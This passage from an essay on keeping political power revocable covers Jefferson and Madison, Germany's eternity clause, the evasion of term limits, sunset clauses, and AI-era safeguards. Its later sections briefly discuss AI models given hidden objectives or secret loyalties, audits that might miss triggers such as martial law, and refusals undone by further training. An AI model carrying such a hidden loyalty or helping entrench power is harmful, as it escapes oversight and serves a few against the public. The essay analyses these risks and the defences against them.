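He gives no calculation for the figure, which rests on a series of judgements, beginning with the likelihood of AGI. When he wrote in 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also judges it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological progress, and fairly likely that such progress would concentrate power and that someone would try to keep that power. Someone who accepted the AGI forecasts but expected several powers to stay evenly matched could reasonably choose a much smaller figure.

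## Rules that keep power revocable

Suppose a country limits its presidents to two terms, but parliament can repeal the limit by a simple majority. A popular president nearing the end of her second term could have it repealed if most of parliament supported her, even though the country adopted the limit to constrain rulers like her. A rule that guarantees turnover therefore has to be harder to change than ordinary law. But if nobody could ever change it, the rule would itself be locked in, along with any mistakes in it.

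### Stable against everything except a vote

In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it may be good to protect an institution from all sources of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In a country set up this way, AI guards would stop a president from cancelling an election and make her leave office if she lost. Voters could still change taxes, schools or marriage laws as often as they liked.

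Finnveden and colleagues admit that building this would take some of the same methods as building a permanent tyranny. They still see a case for it, because some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in. In the earlier example of a society with a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a state with no exit, entrenched protections that cut the yearly risk to 0.001% would lower the chance over 1,000 years from 63% to about 1%.

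The endorsed source of change is hard to define. A government that could make digital copies of its supporters could win any election, so the designers would have to decide in advance who counts as a voter. Reflection is just as hard to protect. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about ways lock-in could happen, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a language model to mediate group discussions of divisive issues. The groups ended up less divided. Such a mediator might help a society reflect, but whoever trained it could also steer the conclusions.

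The designers would also have to decide whether voters may abolish voting. If they may, a single panic could be enough to end elections. Suppose a country votes every four years, and each election has a 5% chance of producing a majority for abolition. The first majority for abolition would take about 80 years on average. If abolition required majorities in three consecutive elections, the average wait would be over 30,000 years. That figure assumes the elections are independent, which they would not be if the winners of the first vote could silence their opponents before the next one.

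### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution, Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it during their lives but keep no rights over it after death. He concluded that debts, laws and constitutions should lapse when the people who made them are dead.

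Jefferson calculated when a law should expire from a French table of 23,994 deaths. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always have 348,417 people over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years, after which the adults who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority. He concluded that anyone who enforced it for longer would be acting by force and not by right.

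Jefferson argued that the living would find it hard to repeal laws they dislike, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them and the people can't easily assemble to make their wishes known. A law with an expiry date ends without anyone having to overcome these obstacles.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied five months later that the obstacles to repealing bad laws would also make it hard to renew good ones. If a third of legislators can block any bill, they can keep a bad law by blocking its repeal, but they could also end a good law by blocking its renewal if every law expired. Madison feared that most property rights would lapse when the laws expired, and that people who wanted to restore those rights would fight people who wanted to redistribute the property. Land would lose value as the date approached, and nobody would have much reason to improve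 it.

Madison also pointed out that some debts benefit people who are not yet born, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion. He preferred the usual view that people tacitly consent to a law when they leave it in place, although he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unfair burdens. Madison seems right about constitutions and property, where a gap in the law could be disastrous. Jefferson's argument is stronger for special powers, such as permission to detain people without trial, because a gap may do little harm and the holders of the power will always resist repeal.

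Jefferson's 19-year term depends on how quickly adults die. If ageing ended and adults had only a 0.1% chance of dying each year, half of them would still be alive after about 690 years, and his method would let a law last that long. A legislature could keep the 19-year term, but it would need a different justification.

### Germany's permanent clause

The West Germans who wrote their country's constitution, the Basic Law, worried more about what a current majority might do than about the hold of past generations. In 1933 the German parliament had passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of the deputies who would have voted against it, but they took care to get the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for an amendment.

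The Basic Law of 1949 also allows amendments by two-thirds majorities, now in both houses, but its "eternity clause" bars changes to some principles. These include human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into states. Everything else can be amended, and *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update?* (2026) counts about 70 amendments since 1949.

The clause protects future voters from a present majority that wants to abolish voting. Like the proposal by Finnveden and colleagues, it fixes the source of change and leaves most outcomes open. But it also fixes some things a later generation might sensibly want to alter. For example, no amendment could abolish Germany's states, even if Germans came to think the states did more harm than good.

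Germans can still replace the eternity clause, because another article lets the people freely adopt an entirely new constitution. Lawyers have debated whether parliament could first repeal the clause, which does not explicitly protect itself, and then amend the provisions it protects. Most think it could not. Jefferson's principle raises a similar puzzle, since a law under which all laws expire after 19 years would itself expire after 19 years. He avoided this by treating his principle as part of natural law.

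Germany's eternity clause depends on independent judges to enforce it and on soldiers and officials who are willing to obey them. The clause would have made the Enabling Act unlawful, but it is much less clear that this would have stopped Hitler.

### Older devices, with and without death

Societies have long used narrower rules to limit how long people keep power or property. Some of these rules depend on people dying:

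| Device | Relies on death? | Would it work on people who do not age? | Would it work on institutions run by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term limits | No | Yes | Only if the AI systems do not stay loyal to the old leader |
| Sunset clauses | No | Yes | Only if people decide on each renewal |
| Inheritance taxes | Yes | No, unless the tax falls due on fixed dates | No, for the same reason |
| Rule against perpetuities | Yes, in its traditional form | Only with a fixed number of years | Only with a fixed number of years |
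| Rotation and selection by lot | No | Yes | Only if office-holders do more than approve the AI's advice |

### Term limits and how presidents evade them

American presidents kept to two terms by custom for nearly 150 years, until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections. *Can a US president run for a third term?* (Osborne, 2026) recounts that a constitutional amendment made the limit binding in 1951. It still constrains presidents who want to stay in office. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Donald Trump said that he would like a third term but that the amendment prevented it (*I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance*, Free Press Journal).

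Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton found in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011) that leaders of consolidated democracies observe term limits remarkably often. They think the clarity of the rule helps, since anyone can tell when a leader has served two terms.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office. About two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, so roughly two in nine overstayed. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of those who reached the end of their last term tried to stay.

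None of the presidents who tried to overstay simply ignored the constitution. Two thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and 40% of the attempts at amendment failed. Some presidents instead introduced a new constitution and claimed that it reset their term count, which worked every time. Others asked judges to interpret the term limit away, which failed only once. Colombia's constitutional court was the only one to stop a president from overstaying. Niger's court tried to stop one and failed, and courts helped in 30% of the cases in which a president succeeded.

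Popular resistance was the usual reason attempts failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament building. This pattern fits awkwardly with evidence from Dahl and colleagues that mass protest has become less effective against leaders. People may unite more easily to defend a clear rule that a president is about to break than to demand a new regime.

El Salvador shows how judges, and then legislators, can help a president stay in office. According to W Radio's *¿Bukele puede reelegirse por tercera vez?* (2026), judges who had replaced dismissed members of the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term. He won it in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature, which his party controls, removed the term limit, lengthened the term from five years to six and abolished the run-off vote. On 19 November 2026 he registered as a candidate for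 a third term.

In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) used data on leaders and constitutions from 1875 to 2015. They found that presidents with authoritarian ambitions stayed in office more than 40% longer when they removed term limits. If the yearly chance of removal is constant, a 40% longer stay means that chance falls by a little under a third, for example from 10% to about 7%. The average time in power then rises from 10 years to 14, and the chance of lasting 30 years more than doubles, from about 4% to 11%.

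Some of the difference may arise because a president who can get rid of a term limit probably has a loyal party, a weak opposition or both, and might have lasted longer anyway. Maboudi and colleagues argue that removing the limit itself also helps a ruler stay in power, by letting him gather power at the expense of his most ambitious allies, who would otherwise expect their turn.

The main objection to term limits is that they stop voters from keeping a leader they want. Veja's *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição* (2026) reports that 55 to 70% of Salvadorans intend to vote for Bukele, whose campaign against gangs has sharply reduced murders, and that each of his rivals is below 10%. A country could pass Popper's test without term limits if its elections stayed fair. But Ginsburg and colleagues describe a term limit as a precommitment against keeping a popular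 leader, and popularity gives a leader the chance to make later elections unfair. Dixon and Landau add in *Constitutional End Games* (2020) that the limit applies just when a president has an overwhelming incentive to evade it.

AI could make it much easier for presidents to evade term limits by choosing a successor they expect to control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev. Versteeg and colleagues found that two thirds of the attempts they studied failed. A president who left behind a police force, a tax office and an intelligence service run by AI systems that he still controlled would not need such a reliable successor. The successor could hold every formal power and still be unable to get an order carried out.

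### Laws that expire

A sunset clause applies Jefferson's idea to a single law, which expires unless the legislature renews it. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have lost the legal power to punish deserters. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

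Modern legislatures often renew expiring laws with little thought. Congress put expiry dates on many of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The need to renew the others forced a debate, but Congress extended them several times, and they did not lapse until 2020.

Expiry can also remove a check on power. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a temporary law that let independent prosecutors investigate senior officials, including the president. By 1999 both parties had suffered from such investigations, and Congress let the law expire. Expiry dates are therefore safer on powers than on the rules that restrain them.

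A sunset clause works partly because renewing a law takes effort and somebody has to defend it in public. If AI systems drafted the renewal, wrote the supporting report and managed the votes, that effort would nearly disappear. For the clause to still work, people would have to make the decision themselves, after hearing from someone who wanted the law to lapse.

### Limits on inheritance

Jefferson thought children inherit under society's laws, not by natural right, so society may change the terms. A 40% tax on inheritances, charged once every thirty years or so as each generation dies, takes as much from a fortune as a yearly tax of about 1.7%. An owner who never died would never pay it, and neither would a company or a trust run by AI.

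The remedy is to charge inheritance tax on fixed dates rather than at death. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6% of their value above a threshold every ten years, because trusts have no date of death. Three of these charges take about 17% of the taxable amount over thirty years, so the rate would have to be much higher to match a 40% inheritance tax. Owners could avoid the charges by moving their money abroad.

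The rule against perpetuities limits how long a dead person can control property. In its traditional English form, it requires any uncertainty about who will own the property to end within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the arrangement began. Lawyers extended this period by naming all the living descendants of a monarch, since at least one of them would probably live to be very old. If one of those descendants stopped ageing, the period might last for a thousand years.

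English law now limits most new trusts to a fixed period of 125 years, which would work even if people stopped dying. But South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983 and has attracted a large trust industry, and other American states have since removed their limits or extended them to several centuries. A family that wants to tie up its wealth forever can avoid the limits elsewhere by setting up its trust in a state that has none.

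### Rotation and selection by lot

Ancient Athens chose the 500 members of its council by lot for one-year terms, and no citizen could serve more than twice. A rich man could not buy a seat or make himself indispensable there. The Athenians made an exception for generals, whom they elected for skill and could re-elect without limit. Pericles held the post for about fifteen years in a row and became the most powerful man in the city.

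Whoever runs a lottery for public office can rig it. Fifteenth-century Florence filled its highest offices by drawing names from bags. The Medici kept the draw but arranged for their allies to choose which names went into the bags.

A lottery would work among people who did not age, though lifetime limits on service might need changing. If 30,000 eligible citizens never died and nobody else came of age, a council like the Athenian one would run out of candidates after 120 years. It could avoid this by letting people serve again after a long gap.

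Amateurs who serve for a year depend on permanent staff, which is a more serious objection if the staff are AI systems. *Here Are The Pathways* cites evidence that people supervising an automated system tend to defer to it. If council members did the same, replacing them every year would change very little. Rotating the AI systems as well would help only if they came from different developers and did not share faults.

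### AI that refuses to help seize power

In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed help from people who might refuse. Developers could try to preserve this obstacle by training AI to refuse as well, and some have begun to. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them, without exception, to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and is acting openly. This applies even to requests from Anthropic. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

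The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life. Both documents are voluntary promises, and each company can rewrite its own.

Binding AI laws deal mostly with dangers other than seizures of power. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it may not cover a bloodless seizure of power. The European Union's AI Act has banned some tools of control, including social scoring, since February 2025, and it restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. However, it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the ones a coup would most likely need. Neither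 law specifically requires developers to make models refuse to help with a coup.

Even a sincere developer would struggle to define illegitimate power. Suppose an official in El Salvador had asked an AI system to draft the amendment that abolished term limits. The legislature had the votes and followed a legal procedure, and most voters supported the president, but the judges who had earlier allowed him to run for re-election owed their posts to a purge of the court. The system would have to either overrule an elected legislature or help remove a limit on power. A system that refused to help with anything illegal would also be unable to help people organise a banned strike against a dictator.

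The other weakness is enforcement, because a government determined to entrench itself could order a developer to remove the refusals, or could train its own model. The dispatcher experiment showed that a little contrary training can undo most of a model's commitment to a principle. Refusals would probably work best against a small group that had to use someone else's AI.

### Checks for hidden loyalties

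A model that refuses to help with coups could still be secretly loyal to one person. *AI-enabled coups* proposed audits to find such loyalties before anyone relies on the model. According to *Here Are The Pathways*, researchers have already shown that developers can give language models objectives that are hard to detect in normal use. An auditor can search the training data for harmful material, try to get the model to reveal what its training rewarded, or examine its internal workings.

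An audit can miss a loyalty that activates only in rare circumstances, such as a declaration of martial law. It also covers only the version of the model the auditors saw. A government could check that it had received the same version by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but any further training would change the model and require another audit.

The plotters might include employees of the developer or officials of the government buying the system. Using auditors who answer to different people, including the opposition parties in parliament, would make a cover-up harder. But each auditor would need access to some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and could leak or steal them.

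### Shared control

Several people or institutions could also hold the keys to the most capable systems, so that nobody could use them alone. Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt:

| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the system | Chance that corrupt keyholders can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
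| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to agree looks best here, but it gives much less protection if one president appoints all five. The keyholders might also approve whatever their AI advisers recommended.

Countries would find it harder to share control, because each would have to trust the others not to build a secret system. *Here Are The Pathways* describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons. States have pledged not to let AI control nuclear decisions, but nobody can verify the pledges, because checking them would mean revealing military secrets. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could one day jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, then give those systems the power to enforce it. Each side would still need to be sure that the other had not secretly made the systems loyal to its own side.

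Dispersing power also has dangers. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could block parliament's decisions. This veto protected nobles from royal tyranny, but foreign powers bribed deputies to use it. The country weakened, and its neighbours eventually divided it among themselves.

A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways* argued that concentrated power isn't necessarily bad if the AI in charge has good values, whereas rival AI systems might commit atrocities to blackmail one another. The author agreed that dispersed power could end badly, but focused on concentrated power because it tends to be stable and has clearer points for intervention. That is a sensible reason to study concentrated power, but it doesn't show that wide access to dangerous AI would be safer.

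### Expiry dates for AI enforcement

Parliament's old power over military discipline suggests a way to keep AI guards revocable. Their authority could expire after a year unless an elected parliament, or an assembly chosen by lot, voted to renew it. The machines could be built to stop working without a new authorisation code. A president who dismissed parliament would then have a limited time before his guards shut down.

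He might use that time to copy the codes, alter the clocks or replace the hardware, so the people who could issue a new code would need to be out of his reach. Madison's objection also applies, because if parliament could not agree, the country might lose its police overnight, and a foreign enemy would know the date. The country could reduce this danger by letting the authority lapse in stages and keeping enough trained human officers to take over. That reserve would be expensive, and governments would be tempted to cut it after a few decades without an emergency.

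Some AI-enforced rules should probably never expire. If a ban on engineered plagues lapsed for even a week, someone might have time to release one. Parliament could make the ban permanent but require regular renewal of the surveillance powers used to enforce it. If a renewal vote failed, a narrower set of powers would take effect.
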